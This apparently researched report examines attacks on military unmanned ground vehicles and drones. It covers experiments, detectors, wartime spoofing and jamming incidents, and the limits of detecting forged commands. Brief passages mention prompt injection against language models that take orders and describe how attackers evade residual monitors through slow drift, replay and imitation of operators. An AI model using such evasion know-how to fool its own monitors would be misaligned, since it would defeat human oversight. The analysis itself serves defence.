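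None of these studies used a military robot, so their percentages do not carry over to the GVR-BOT, but they show why the perfect detection rate in the GVR-BOT experiment should not be taken as a forecast for other attacks. Santoso and Finn list trials on drones and other platforms as future work, as well as changes to help the network learn from limited data. Unlike many others, their experiment had the advantage of using a real robot built for army research. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey of remotely operated robots, found that most data and tests for such detectors still use generic ROS traffic.

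### Detecting an attack and preventing it

Santoso and Finn measured how well their network detected attacks by having it label samples of data as normal or as an attack. They report no test in which the system blocked the false data or returned control to the operator. However, when UniSA announced the work in October 2023, it said the algorithm was "99% successful in preventing a malicious attack" and could shut one down in seconds.

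The 99% figure is accuracy, the share of all samples that the detector labeled correctly, not the share of attacks it caught. With one sample per image and the vote, the network correctly labeled 100% of attack samples and 98.4% of normal ones, for an overall accuracy of 99.2%. SecurityWeek's *Academics Devise Cyber Intrusion Detection System for Unmanned Robots* described the result more carefully, as 99% accuracy in identifying attacks. The researchers may have contributed to the confusion by describing their framework as designed "to prevent man-in-the-middle cyber-attacks".

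The difference matters on a moving robot because the GVR-BOT, at top speed, travels 60 centimeters in the 0.3 seconds that three single-sample images cover. Once an attack is detected, a system still has to stop the robot, ignore the false messages or find another source of orders. Each of these responses can go wrong, and a false alarm could trigger any of them during normal driving.

### Brakes, generator and emergency stop on the THeMIS

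FFI's THeMIS, which the researchers call Tor, has a high-voltage battery, a diesel generator and an electric motor for each track. It can drive at 20 kilometers per hour. The operator wears a vest with a tablet and a handheld controller, which communicate with the vehicle by radio.

Tor has two main computers. Milrem's computer controls the motors, brakes and generator, and only Milrem can change its software. FFI's computer handles the sensors and runs the autonomous driving software, along with a controller program that sends drive orders to Milrem's computer. The two computers exchange messages through ROS 2.

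In the 2022 paper *Towards data-driven autonomous cyber defence for military unmanned vehicles*, Kaasen, Grov and colleagues assumed that an enemy had compromised one of the vehicle's components before the mission, for example through a supplier. To imitate this, they connected a separate computer directly to the vehicle's internal network. Because some attacks could damage the vehicle, they tried them in a simulator first and then ran some of them on Tor.

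In the generator attack, the separate computer sent messages falsely reporting no power. Tor's generator shut down at once and several relays switched. The generator restarted after a couple of seconds, soon stopped again, and repeated this cycle until the researchers ended the attack to avoid damaging it. In the simulator, the same attack had also turned off the high-voltage system, and afterward the generator got stuck in its warm-up phase.

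False emergency-stop messages halted Tor immediately. The controller program on FFI's computer then stopped sending orders, and the operators lost control of the vehicle. They could regain control only by first putting Tor into its idle state with a game controller they also used for driving.

The brake attack also stopped Tor at once. The researchers had worried that the motors might be damaged by pushing against the brakes, so they sent drive orders while the brakes were on. Milrem's software did not pass the orders to the motors. This safeguard protects the machinery, but it also helps an attacker who only wants to keep the vehicle in place, because it blocks the operator's genuine drive orders. In the simulator, the controller program did not detect that the brakes had been applied and kept sending drive orders.

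An emergency stop has to work quickly and override other orders to be of much use in an accident. These properties also make it valuable to an attacker who can send a false message. The attacker doesn't need to know how to drive the vehicle, and an operator may at first mistake a sudden stop for a malfunction.

The researchers also flooded the network with meaningless data, targeting the radio connection, which they expected to be the weakest part. A light flood delayed the video by only a few milliseconds, but the delay had reached 1.7 seconds by the time the connection failed. The video froze on its last frame, the telemetry disappeared, and the operator's vest controller lost contact with the vehicle. Video and telemetry returned when the flood ended, although the tests also caused unexpected faults that required a restart.

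A different flood, made of valid ROS 2 messages, did not slow the network, and the researchers could not explain why. The messages did switch Tor's lights on and off, which confirmed that the vehicle had received and acted on them.

### What the tests demonstrated

Kaasen and colleagues list more attacks than they carried out. They list false drive commands to the THeMIS, for example, but did not try them, even in the simulator. The table separates what either team made a real vehicle do from what the two papers only describe as possible.

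| Function | Demonstrated on a vehicle | Not demonstrated on a vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Steering and speed | GVR-BOT: false data replaced movement orders, and the robot stopped obeying the operator | GVR-BOT: driving the robot along a path chosen by the attacker. THeMIS: false drive commands, including small changes of direction that cause a collision |
| Brakes | THeMIS: false messages applied the brakes, and the vehicle ignored drive orders while they were on | THeMIS: releasing the brakes, which could let the vehicle move uncontrolled |
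| Power | THeMIS: false messages repeatedly shut down the generator | THeMIS: direct attacks on the high-voltage or cooling system; physical damage from repeated switching |
| Emergency stop | THeMIS: false messages triggered the stop, and recovery needed a specific action by the operator | THeMIS: disabling the emergency stop, or overriding it with a separate emergency mode |
| Video | THeMIS: a flood of data froze the picture | Neither paper describes an attempt to replace the video with a false picture |

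Every demonstrated attack in the table stopped a vehicle, left it unresponsive or cut off information. Neither team took a vehicle somewhere its operator had not sent it, and neither tested whether autonomous driving software would drive to a false destination. A stopped vehicle can still fail its mission or be captured. A Moscow research center has offered a reward to anyone who captures a THeMIS and delivers it to the Russian armed forces, according to a separate study of the vehicle, *Exploring reinforcement learning for incident response in autonomous military vehicles* (Madsen, Grov and colleagues, 2024).

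Neither experiment tested a weapon, so they provide no evidence about whether false messages could aim or fire one. Armed versions of the THeMIS do exist. FFI's *The European Defence Agency tested unmanned combat vehicles in Norway* describes a European trial in February 2026 in which FFI and the Norwegian company Kongsberg took part with a THeMIS that carried a remotely controlled weapon station. Unintentional interference disrupted communications before the trial's demonstration.

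The THeMIS tests were also limited because Kaasen and colleagues ran them with ROS 2's security functions off, as Milrem's restrictions on its software prevented them from switching these on. The functions would have made it harder for the separate computer to join the network. The researchers expect them to do little against the attacker they had in mind, a trusted component that already holds the necessary keys, but they did not test this. Kaasen's master's thesis from the same year, *Threats and Attacks for Unmanned Ground Vehicles in a Military Context*, might contain more detail, but the University of Oslo has embargoed it until 3022.

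### A detector trained mostly on attacks

Kaasen and colleagues also built a simple detector that, unlike the GVR-BOT's, examined the messages themselves. It used a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that a program learns from examples, to sort data packets by features of the protocols that carried them.

The researchers had captured about 317,000 attack packets and 18,000 normal ones during simulated attacks. They trained the decision tree on 70% of the packets and tested it on the other 30%. It missed fewer than 1% of the attack packets and wrongly flagged about 5% of the normal ones. That 5% error rate would cause many false alarms in service, where nearly all the packets would be normal.

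Attacks made up almost 95% of the packets, whereas most packets a vehicle receives are normally legitimate. A program that called every packet an attack would therefore have been right almost 95% of the time. Many of the attacks also sent floods of false messages. If near-copies from the same flood ended up in both the training and test data, the decision tree had an easy task. Roy and Minu measured this effect in their own data. When they split connections at random, so that parts of the same recording appeared in both the training and test data, the share of attacks their detector caught rose by as much as 14 percentage points.

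A second FFI detector learned only from normal traffic. It predicted each packet's likely destination and raised an alarm when the actual destination seemed too improbable. Three versions reached 99% accuracy. This approach does not need examples of attacks, which is useful when the form of the next attack is unknown. But if a compromised component sends a false brake order to the program that normally receives brake orders, the traffic might not look unusual.

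Kaasen and colleagues present both detectors as a proof of concept. They did not analyze how realistic their normal traffic was, and they thought more realistic traffic would probably weaken the results considerably. A vehicle on a real mission would switch between tasks, sometimes lose its radio link and use sensors in ways the test data did not include.

### Responding without an operator

Madsen and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the 2022 tests, later studied what a THeMIS could do after an alarm if no operator was in contact. They assumed that another system had already detected the attack. Their program learned by trying actions and adjusting to a score, a method called reinforcement learning. It could switch the brakes, generator and high-voltage system on or off, or do nothing.

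The scoring rewarded the program for keeping the vehicle moving and penalized it for interfering when nothing was wrong. The program earned 1 point for each step of driving, plus another point if it left the vehicle alone. It lost 10 points for any other action while the vehicle was driving. When the vehicle was stationary, the program lost 1 point per step, or 2 if it did nothing. It earned 50 points if the vehicle reached the goal and lost 10 if time ran out.

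In a simple simulation, Madsen and colleagues placed the goal 800 steps away and allowed 1,800 steps to reach it. A trip without attacks would earn about 1,650 points. With a 10% chance of an attack, the better of two learning methods averaged −108 points over three test trips and took about 1,587 steps. They call both methods successful, and one had clearly outperformed random choices in an earlier test. But the better method's program still spent much of the trip standing still, taking unnecessary actions, or both.

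They then ran the trained programs on a real THeMIS. The vehicle accelerated, stopped when attacked, and accelerated again when the program responded. It moved jerkily, and its tracks started only after a short delay that the simulation had not included. Programs trained only in a simple simulation could therefore send working commands to a military vehicle. However, the attacks appear to have been simpler than those of 2022. As in the simulator, the test software represented a disabled component by ordering the vehicle to stop.

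Switching a component back on also leaves the compromised part on the network, where it can send the same false message again. The vehicle could then keep stopping and starting until it runs out of time. Madsen and colleagues did not measure how well the real THeMIS achieved its mission of reaching a given point safely and on time.

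## What has happened in real conflicts

The public record appears to contain no well-documented case of an enemy taking over an unmanned vehicle's command link in a conflict. Armed forces and militants have eavesdropped on drones, jammed them and sent them false position signals. Officials and journalists have sometimes described such incidents as taking control of the drone, but the published details either fit another kind of attack better or are too sparse to show which kind it was.

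| Date | Vehicle | Who says what happened | Public evidence | Attack type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2009 | US Predator drones over Iraq | US officials: militants recorded their video | Officials' descriptions of files on captured laptops | Eavesdropping |
| December 2011 | US RQ-170 stealth drone in Iran | Iranian engineer: Iran jammed its link and falsified its position. US officials: it malfunctioned | Television pictures of the aircraft | Disputed: jamming and navigation spoofing, or no attack |
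| Undated | Russian Takhion reconnaissance drone | Ukrainian special forces: they landed it by electronic warfare | The forces' statement | Unknown |
| December 2025 | Russian Shahed attack drones near Odesa | A journalist: false signals made some of them land | Videos from the area | Navigation spoofing |
| May 2026 | Ukrainian drones in the Baltic states | Lithuanian and Ukrainian officials: Russia diverted them | A damaged fuel depot, a shootdown, Lithuania's count of transmitters | Navigation spoofing |
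| July 2026 | Ukrainian copter drone | A Russian war correspondent: a soldier watched its video | The correspondent's account | Eavesdropping |
| September 2026 | Russian Gerbera drone in Lithuania | Lithuania's president: Ukrainian electronic warfare probably diverted it | The shootdown | Unknown |
| October 2026 | Planning software for German-made Vector drones | The manufacturer and *Der Spiegel*: attackers planted a false update | The manufacturer's statement | Malicious software that did not reach the drones |
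| November 2026 | Russian Shaheds flown by remote control over Kyiv | A Ukrainian government adviser: jammers across the city block the link | The adviser's account | Jamming |

### Drone video in Iraq

In December 2008, US forces in Iraq captured a Shiite militant whose laptop contained recorded video from US drones. They found more recordings on other militants' laptops in July 2009, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *Insurgents intercepted drone spy video feeds*. The drones sent the video unencrypted, and the militants recorded it with commercial software that cost about $26. The software's developer told reporters that it was meant for capturing legal downloads such as music and films, according to *US fixed drones hacked by Iraqi insurgents* (2009).

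Despite that headline, Dale Meyerrose, a former chief information officer of the US intelligence community, said that "there was no hacking" and compared the militants to criminals who listen to police radio. A senior defense official said there was no evidence that the militants had jammed the drones or taken control of them. The official had a reason to be reassuring, but the recordings are consistent with the statement, because the militants needed only a receiver to make them.

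Intercepting the video alone was still useful to the militants, because it could show them which buildings and roads the US military was watching. The military had known about the weakness for more than a decade but assumed adversaries could not exploit it. Fixing it was slow because at least 600 vehicles and thousands of ground stations needed new encryption.

### Iran's capture of the RQ-170

In December 2011, Iran captured an RQ-170 Sentinel, an unarmed US stealth drone. Cobb's *Iran Shoots Down U.S. Drone Amid Evidence of Growing Western Covert Programs* reported that Iran's armed forces at first said they had shot the drone down. The United States confirmed that it had lost a drone. Iranian television then showed an aircraft that looked largely intact.

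An unnamed Iranian engineer gave a different explanation in The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*. In this account, Iranian specialists first jammed the drone's communications, which made it switch to autopilot. They then sent false GPS signals, so that the drone landed in Iran at a place its navigation system identified as its base in Afghanistan. The engineer said they did this "without having to crack the remote-control signals", so even if the account is true, Iran did not take over the command link.

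US officials blamed a malfunction, and one called the Iranian claim "ludicrous". Jack Goldsmith, an American law professor, also doubted it in *Iran Hijacked U.S. Drone?* (2011). Experts quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Did Iran hijack the 'beast'?* said Iran would have had to find a stealth aircraft flying at perhaps 40,000 feet, jam an encrypted positioning signal for a long time, and substitute a false signal that the drone would accept. Some thought Iran's radar could not have found the drone. A specialist website countered that a system Iran had recently bought from Russia might have picked up the drone's own transmissions.

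The engineer said the team had simplified the task by choosing a landing place at almost the same altitude as the Afghan base and on the same line of latitude or longitude, which left only one coordinate to falsify. That would make the calculation easier, but the drone would still have to accept the false signal, so the objection about encryption remains. Another problem is that, according to The Aviationist's *Infographic* (2011), the RQ-170's procedure for a lost link did not include landing by itself at its home base. If that is correct, a false position could have brought the drone to the right place in Iran, but something else must have made it land. One of the experts thought Iran would have needed software that could produce signals compatible with the drone's own. That would be closer to taking over the command link, which the engineer did not claim to have done.

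The damage to the drone could fit either account. Iran hid the underside behind banners when it showed the drone on television. The engineer said the drone had scraped its belly because the altitude of the landing site was a few meters off. US experts thought a rough landing after a malfunction could have caused the damage, and most considered a malfunction more likely. The drone's flight records might show which account is right, but Iran has the drone.

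Whatever brought it down, the capture gave Iran an aircraft to study. Studying a lost vehicle can help an enemy attack others. The engineer said that Iran had developed its methods by taking apart less advanced US drones that it had captured or shot down earlier.

### Claims of control in Ukraine

The clearest claim of a takeover in the war in Ukraine concerns a Takhion, a Russian reconnaissance drone. Ukrinform's *SOF unit seizes Russian recon drone in Chernihiv region* reports that Ukrainian special forces "managed to intercept control" of the drone and land it safely. That phrase is the news agency's own, and the military statement it quotes says only that the soldiers used an electronic warfare system to land the drone in good condition. A second report, Ukrinform's *Ukrainian special operations fighters land Russian reconnaissance drone in Sumy region*, doesn't give a method either,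 and its headline and text name different regions. The soldiers may have forged a landing order, but they could also have jammed the link until the drone landed by itself, or given it a false position.

A December 2025 headline, *Ukrainians Are Secretly Taking Control Of Russia's Shahed Drones* (Axe, 2025), makes a similar claim about the long-range attack drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. The article describes navigation spoofing that makes some Shaheds measure their altitude as higher than it is. In a simplified example, a drone is set to fly at 200 meters, and false signals add 300 meters to its measured altitude. The autopilot descends to correct the error. The drone would measure 300 meters even on the ground, so it keeps descending under its original orders until it lands.

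Axe based this on videos from around Odesa during one large attack. The Ukrainian air force reported shooting down or suppressing 417 Shaheds, but that figure does not show how many landed because of spoofing.

Russian state media claimed in July that a Russian soldier had penetrated the system of a Ukrainian drone (Теляшев, 2026, *Боец РФ внедрился в систему украинского БПЛА в режиме реального времени*). The war correspondent quoted in the article describes the soldier as an invisible passenger who saw through the drone's camera. This is eavesdropping, like the interceptions in Iraq. The correspondent says Russian forces already use the technique widely.

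Ukrainian soldiers also speak of "landing" drones when they mean suppressing them. ArmyInform's *Neutralized in midair* (2026) uses the word, in quotation marks, for Russian drones that lost their connection. It adds that the specialists can sometimes see what is on the enemy's monitors.

Jamming is far better documented than forged commands. Ukraine's 7th Air Assault Corps said in *95% of enemy drones neutralized by EW systems* (2025) that it suppressed up to 95% of enemy drones electronically. This is the corps's own maximum, not an independent average, but it suggests why a unit might not bother to forge commands. A jammer can also work against many drone models without sending a valid message to any of them.

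Ukraine also chose to jam the command link when Russian operators began to steer Shaheds over Kyiv by radio from Russian territory. *Anti-MESH Dome Deployed in Kyiv to Disrupt Shahed Communications* (Safronov, 2026) reports that Ukraine installed jamming equipment at hundreds of places in the city within weeks. Serhii Beskrestnov, a government adviser known as Flash, said this had forced the Russians to pause and modify their drones. Ukraine may also have tried to take over some Shaheds, but its public effort was to jam them.

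Both sides now also use drones that have no radio link. Drones guided by fiber-optic cable made up 70% of those used by Ukraine's National Guard in September 2026, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). Euromaidan Press reported in *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) that in July Ukraine shot down a version of Russia's Molniya attack drone that needs neither an operator nor a radio link. An attacker cannot forge orders in flight to a drone with no radio link, but could still target the software and mission data loaded before takeoff.

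### Attacks on the operator's software

In an attack discovered in October 2026, unknown attackers entered the networks of Quantum Systems, a German drone manufacturer, and placed malicious software on its update server, according to Militarnyi's *Cyberattack on Quantum Systems* (2026). They disguised it as an update for the program that plans flights for Vector reconnaissance drones, which both Ukraine and the German armed forces use. The false update spread to servers of the German military and other customers before an inspection found it, but it did not reach the drones.

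Signing orders does not protect against altered planning software. However, Militarnyi does not report what this software was meant to do, and Quantum Systems said it had posed no risk to drone operations. The German military still temporarily grounded all its drones from the company, so the attackers took these drones out of use without sending them any commands.

In 2011 a virus also infected US ground-station computers from which pilots at a Nevada air base flew Predator and Reaper drones, and recorded what the pilots typed, according to The Christian Science Monitor. The published description mentions spying but no false orders. Ukraine's military intelligence has said it disabled a program that Russian forces use to adapt commercial drones for combat, as Ukrainian News reported in *Russians had drone control program failure due to Defense Intelligence cyberattack*. Disabling the program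 would not give Ukraine control of the drones.

### Why outsiders might miss a takeover

A drone that turns around and lands behind enemy lines may have obeyed a forged order, followed a false position, carried out its own procedure for a lost link, or broken down. These can look the same on video. Investigators would need the drone's record of the orders it accepted, or a recording of the signals around it, to tell them apart.

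Governments and armies usually hold that evidence. In December 2026, a rumor spread that Russia was controlling Shaheds through Kyivstar, a Ukrainian mobile network. 24 Канал's *"Флэш" прокомментировал слухи об управлении "Шахедами" через "Киевстар"* (2026) reported that Beskrestnov dismissed the rumor. Specialists examine dozens of downed drones every week and had found none using the mobile network. Hundreds of government monitoring posts also record the drones' signals, but outsiders can't check the conclusion against those recordings.

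An attacker who can take over drones also has good reason to keep the method secret, since the enemy could fix the vulnerability. Harry Raduege, a retired US Air Force general, used this argument against Iran's account of the RQ-170, saying a country with such a capability "would not want to reveal it". But Iran had not announced the method. The engineer spoke to reporters without knowing at first that they would publish the details. In Ukraine, such knowledge circulates in secret. Charter 97's *Ukrainians Have Obtained Secret Information On Vulnerabilities Of Russian UAVs* (2026) reports that an agent at a Russian factory passed confidential documents on Russian drones to Ukraine.

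When a drone disappears, its owner may not know what happened, because the operator has only the last telemetry, which an attacker on the link could have falsified. An army that does discover a takeover may not want to admit it.

Secrecy probably does not fully explain the lack of convincing public evidence of takeovers. Both sides in Ukraine publicize much smaller successes, such as watching an enemy drone's video, and both recover many enemy drones. If takeovers were routine, some convincing evidence would probably have come out by now. Its absence is much weaker evidence against rare operations on valuable targets.

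### Ukrainian drones on NATO territory

In May 2026, Lithuania accused Russia of steering Ukrainian drones into NATO airspace. *How Russia is turning Ukraine’s drones against NATO* (Livingstone, 2026) describes the method as navigation spoofing rather than false orders, carried out by transmitters in Kaliningrad, a Russian region on the Baltic Sea. Lithuania counted 36 of these transmitters, up from three at the start of 2025, and said they could reach 450 kilometers.

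On May 7, a drone hit an oil depot in Latvia and exploded. On May 19, a Romanian fighter jet shot down another over Estonia. This was the first time a NATO aircraft had destroyed a drone thought to be Ukraine's. On May 20, a drone alert sent people in Vilnius, Lithuania's capital, into shelters, closed the airport and emptied parliament.

A Ukrainian official also blamed Russian spoofing, according to Höller's *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation* (2026). Latvia's defense ministry was less certain. It presumed that the drones were Ukrainian and did not rule out that electronic warfare had sent them off course, according to Telegraf.news' *Министр обороны Латвии лишился поста из-за украинских дронов* (2026). Lithuania's count of transmitters shows that Russia could have diverted the drones, but not which signals each drone received.

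It is even harder to establish that Russia meant the drones to reach NATO territory. Livingstone reports that the interference increases whenever Ukrainian drones fly toward Russian targets. Russia would need to transmit at those moments whether it wanted to steer the drones into a neighboring country or only wanted to protect its refineries and ports and did not care where the drones went.

A diverted drone can end up in a country that the diversion was not aimed at, as a case from September 2026 shows. Meduza's *Ukrainian electronic warfare apparently knocked a Russian attack drone off course* (2026) reported that NATO jets shot down a drone over Lithuania, which President Gitanas Nausėda identified as a Russian Gerbera. He said that it had most likely been heading for Ukraine before Ukrainian electronic warfare diverted it, according to The Moscow Times' *Drone Downed in Lithuania Was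 Russian and Likely Aimed at Ukraine* (2026). Ukraine had little to gain from sending it to Lithuania. But UNITED24 Media's *Lithuania’s President Signals Russia May Be Sending Drones* reported that Nausėda has also said Moscow may be sending drones into Baltic and Polish airspace on purpose. Recordings of the false signals could help distinguish these explanations, for instance by showing whether the false positions led drones toward a particular place or merely away from their targets.

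### Who takes the blame

The depot strike damaged only empty tanks, but Latvia's defense minister, Andris Sprūds, lost his post over it. Critics faulted the decision not to shoot the drones down. The political consequences therefore fell on an official of the country that was hit, rather than on Ukraine, which had presumably launched the drone, or Russia, which had possibly diverted it.

NATO condemned the strikes and sent up jets but did not threaten retaliation. No member invoked Article 5, the alliance's mutual defense clause. Later in May, one of Russia's own drones hit an apartment block in Romania and wounded two people. Romania's foreign minister said this strike could justify emergency consultations under Article 4.

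None of these incidents has led to a known court ruling on who is responsible when a diverted or hijacked military vehicle does harm. The state that sent the false signals is an obvious candidate, but it may control the evidence needed for a claim against it. A claimant could also question the owner's decision to launch an armed drone through an area where it knew others were falsifying positions. Neither argument requires proof that anyone chose the building that was hit, though such proof would greatly strengthen the case against the state that sent the signals.

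An attacker might hijack a drone so that its owner is blamed for an attack. In 2011, David Aitel, the head of a US security company, said the worst outcome of a hijacking would be an armed drone firing on friendly troops or an embassy. No such case is publicly known. In August 2026, Lithuania warned that Russia was planning to attack Baltic infrastructure with Ukrainian drones and blame Ukraine, according to Euronews' *Russia plotting 'false flag' using Ukrainian drones, Lithuania warns* (2026). Russia could do this with a captured drone or a copy, without breaking into a command link.

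A country may be accused of a drone attack even when there was no drone. In November 2026, Russian media reported that drones might have struck the Kaliningrad region and that objects had flown in from Lithuania. Lithuania's military replied that the only confirmed fact was that air-raid sirens had sounded, according to Daily Baltic's *Lithuania’s military says Russia uses information attacks to intimidate residents* (2026).

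Physical evidence can be scarce even when a drone really was there. In June 2026, Latvia gave up the search for the remains of a drone a day after it was shot down. LA.LV's *Fragmenti, iespējams, izkaisīti plašā apvidū* (2026) reported that the military thought the pieces might have scattered over a wide area and did not know which country the drone had come from.

The owner of a drone could find it harder to show that it did not order a strike after a forged command than after a false satellite signal. Spoofed drones may hold records of orders to go somewhere other than the place they hit, but after a successful forgery the records would show an order to go to that place, apparently from the owner's operator. The ground station's records could show that the operator never sent the order, but the owner would have to persuade others that nobody had altered them.

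## Why false commands are hard to recognise without a key

Without cryptographic proof of who sent an order, the decision system can judge it only by its content and context: the action ordered, the time, the vehicle's position and its current task. These checks may catch a careless attacker, but no software can use them to detect one who copies the operator's habits closely enough.

### Comparing the attacker with the operator

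Suppose a supply robot receives an order to change its waypoint to a quarry. To judge the order, its software would need to know how often an attacker would send it in these circumstances, and how often the operator would. Bayes' rule combines the two:

odds that the order is false = odds before reading it × (chance that an attacker would send it ÷ chance that the operator would send it)

In this example, one order in 10,000 is false, and the robot has four possible destinations. The table shows how often the operator and two imaginary attackers would choose each one.

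| Destination | Operator | Careless attacker | Copying attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| Depot | 30% | 10% | 30% |
| Ford | 15% | 20% | 15% |
| Quarry | 5% | 60% | 5% |

The careless attacker chooses the quarry 12 times as often as the operator does, so an order to go there raises the odds of a forgery from about 1 in 10,000 to about 12 in 10,000. The order is suspicious but still almost certainly genuine. The copying attacker chooses every destination as often as the operator does, so the ratio is 1 and reading the order does not change the odds.

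A detector for this robot amounts to a list of destinations that trigger an alarm. A list containing only the quarry catches 60% of the careless attacker's orders and wrongly flags 5% of the operator's, a difference of 55 percentage points. Adding the ford raises the two rates to 80% and 20%, a difference of 60 points. No other list gives a larger difference. The operator chooses the bridge and the depot more often than this attacker does, so adding either one would raise the false-alarm rate more than the detection rate.

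Statisticians call this largest possible difference the total variation distance between the two sets of probabilities. It sets a limit on every detector:

true-positive rate − false-positive rate ≤ total variation distance

The proof works like the example. Adding a message to the alarm list raises the true-positive rate by the probability that the attacker sends it, and the false-positive rate by the probability that the operator sends it. The difference between the two rates is therefore greatest when the list contains exactly the messages that the attacker is more likely to send than the operator is. A neural network that also uses the time, the robot's position and its recent orders has far more possible inputs. It still divides them into those that set off an alarm and those that do not, so better training can bring it closer to the limit but not past it.

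If an attacker copies the operator's pattern of orders exactly, the statistical distance between the two sets of orders is zero. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of the operator's orders will also flag 5% of the attacker's, which is no better than flagging orders at random.

An attacker who imitates the operator's usual orders can still do harm by choosing when to send them. For example, the operator may want the robot at the depot today because the bridge is under fire. An order to go to the bridge looks ordinary, and nothing in it shows that the operator did not want it. If the robot's software had a report of the shelling, it could treat the order as unlikely. The attacker therefore has to send orders the operator would give in light of the information available to the software, which gets harder as that information grows.

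Copying the usual pattern of orders also limits what an attacker can make the robot do. If only one order in twenty normally sends the robot to the quarry, an attacker who needs it there tonight cannot wait for that order to come up. A detector can therefore be useful even if it never catches anyone, because attackers have to avoid the more blatant orders to escape it.

Small copying mistakes add up over many messages. If the distance for one message is 2%, the distance for 20 independent messages can be as much as 33%. An attacker who steers a vehicle by remote control has to forge a long stream of corrections, which gives a detector much more evidence than a single forged waypoint would.

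Software can do some of the copying. *Context-Aware Operational Security for Autonomous Drones* (Tufekci and Tunc, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Piggott and colleagues in which language models learned to generate network messages that fit an exchange already under way. The better of two models reached a prediction accuracy of 95.3%. This suggests that an attacker with enough recordings would not have to study the operator's habits by hand, although it does not mean that the model's messages are indistinguishable from real ones.

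Real vehicles also accept far more kinds of command than this robot. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) counts over 300 commands in MAVLink, including ones that change flight settings or release a parachute. It cites earlier research in which seemingly harmless commands made drones crash or misbehave. It calls such attacks extremely difficult to detect, even for monitors that check a drone's behavior against the laws of physics.

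With a secret key, the operator's orders would always carry a valid code, and an attacker without the key could almost never produce one. The distance would then be close to its maximum of 100%, no matter how well the attacker copied everything else.

### Training on genuine orders only

A learned policy, meaning a trained program that turns orders and sensor data into actions, may not recognize false orders even as well as the limit allows. If its designers score it on how well it carries out orders, and every order in training is genuine, refusing an order can only lower its score. For example, a policy that refuses the strangest 1% of 100,000 training orders loses points on 1,000 orders and gains none. Training then pushes it toward obeying strange orders as well.

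An order that comes at an odd hour or contradicts the one before it may be false. But if the right response in training was always to obey, using such clues would not have improved the policy's performance.

This argument is based on how training works, and neither of the military robot experiments tested it. A learned policy might fail to carry out a very unusual order because its training included nothing like it, but nobody could rely on that malfunction as a safeguard. Hand-written autopilots also often accept orders without checking them, but a programmer can find where the code lacks a check and add one.

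Designers can put forged orders into the training data and reward the policy for refusing them. This should help against similar forgeries but may do little against others, just as the industrial detectors that Kus and colleagues tested missed most attacks of some kinds absent from their training. If the forged orders are perfect copies of genuine ones, training cannot help, because the policy can refuse more of them only by refusing more genuine orders too. Language models that take orders in ordinary words are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in text or images that the model reads.

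### When fault tolerance hides an attack

A military vehicle has to keep working with a worn track, a noisy sensor or a poor radio link. The software that makes this possible can also hide the signs of an attack. If an attacker makes a robot's left track run slightly slow, the controller corrects the drift by sending more power to the left motor, and the robot continues in a straight line. A monitor that checks only the robot's path finds nothing wrong. The extra motor current can still be measured, but mud on the track would cause it too.

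An attacker can also mislead a drone about its own position. ArduPilot uses a Kalman filter, a program that predicts the next position from the motion sensors, compares it with the satellite reading, and moves the estimate a fraction of the way toward that reading. This fraction is called the gain. Konapalli and colleagues show that if an attacker adds an offset to the reading, the estimate shifts by the offset multiplied by the gain. With a gain of 0.1, a false offset of 1 meter shifts the estimate by 10 centimeters. The next prediction starts from the shifted estimate, so an attacker who increases the offset slowly can lead the estimate far from the truth without causing a large gap between prediction and reading at any one step.

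Cantelli-Forti and Alamleh found that when a vehicle has backup links, normal-looking telemetry on one link can hide tampering on another. They suggest checking whether the links agree. Software that switches to whichever link works best would keep the vehicle running but might never reveal a disagreement.

### Checking the vehicle's motion

Instead of judging the order, a monitor can check whether the vehicle moves as it should. It predicts the vehicle's next state, such as its position or speed, from the last estimate and the current order, then compares the prediction with the sensors:

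residual = measured state − predicted state

Sensor noise and uneven ground normally cause some difference, so the monitor raises an alarm only when the residuals exceed a threshold. *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems*, by Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues, describes a standard version, the chi-squared test. For a single sensor, the test divides each residual by its usual size (its standard deviation), squares the result, and adds up the most recent squares.

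If a robot's position residual usually has a standard deviation of 20 centimeters, a residual of 30 centimeters is 1.5 standard deviations, which squares to 2.25. Over ten independent readings, the sum of these squares averages 10 in normal driving. A threshold of 18.3 would give a false alarm in 5% of sets of ten. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets larger deviations pass.

Comparing a vehicle's predicted position with its measured position can catch a broken motor or a sudden jump in a sensor reading, but not a forged order that the vehicle carries out properly. Suppose the operator orders a robot to drive north at 2 meters per second for 10 seconds, and an attacker changes "north" to "east". The monitor on the robot has only the altered order, so it predicts a position 20 meters to the east. The robot drives 20.1 meters east. The residual, or difference between the two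 positions, is 10 centimeters, which could also occur on a normal drive.

A residual appears only when the vehicle does not carry out the order it received. This happened with the GVR-BOT, whose motors stopped following the operator's controller.

The same test is much more useful at the ground station, where the software has the original order. It would predict a position 20 meters north, receive a report of 20.1 meters east, and find a discrepancy of about 28 meters. To hide the discrepancy, the attacker must also falsify the robot's reports.

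Attackers who tamper with sensors can also work within the threshold. *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025) explains that residual tests on drones respond well to a sudden offset, because the error grows quickly, but raise no alarm during a slow drift until it is large enough to affect the drone's estimate of its state. *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery* (2026) describes attackers who choose false readings that keep the residuals within the range the detector accepts. Researchers first demonstrated this method against software that estimates the state of power grids.

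### Replaying old reports

The simplest way to falsify a vehicle's reports is to record them while everything is normal and play them back during the attack. *Dynamic Watermarking* (2016) describes how Stuxnet, malware that destroyed centrifuges at a uranium enrichment plant, used this method. It recorded 21 seconds of sensor values before each attack, then repeated them in a loop while the centrifuges ran at damaging speeds, so that neither the alarm software nor the staff would notice.

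Mo and Sinopoli modelled this kind of attack mathematically. According to the summary in CITRIS's *TRUST Security Seminar*, their attacker does not know how the controlled system behaves, only that it should be in a steady state during the attack. The summary compares the attack to burglars replaying old security video during a break-in. The system they analysed uses a chi-squared test to detect failures.

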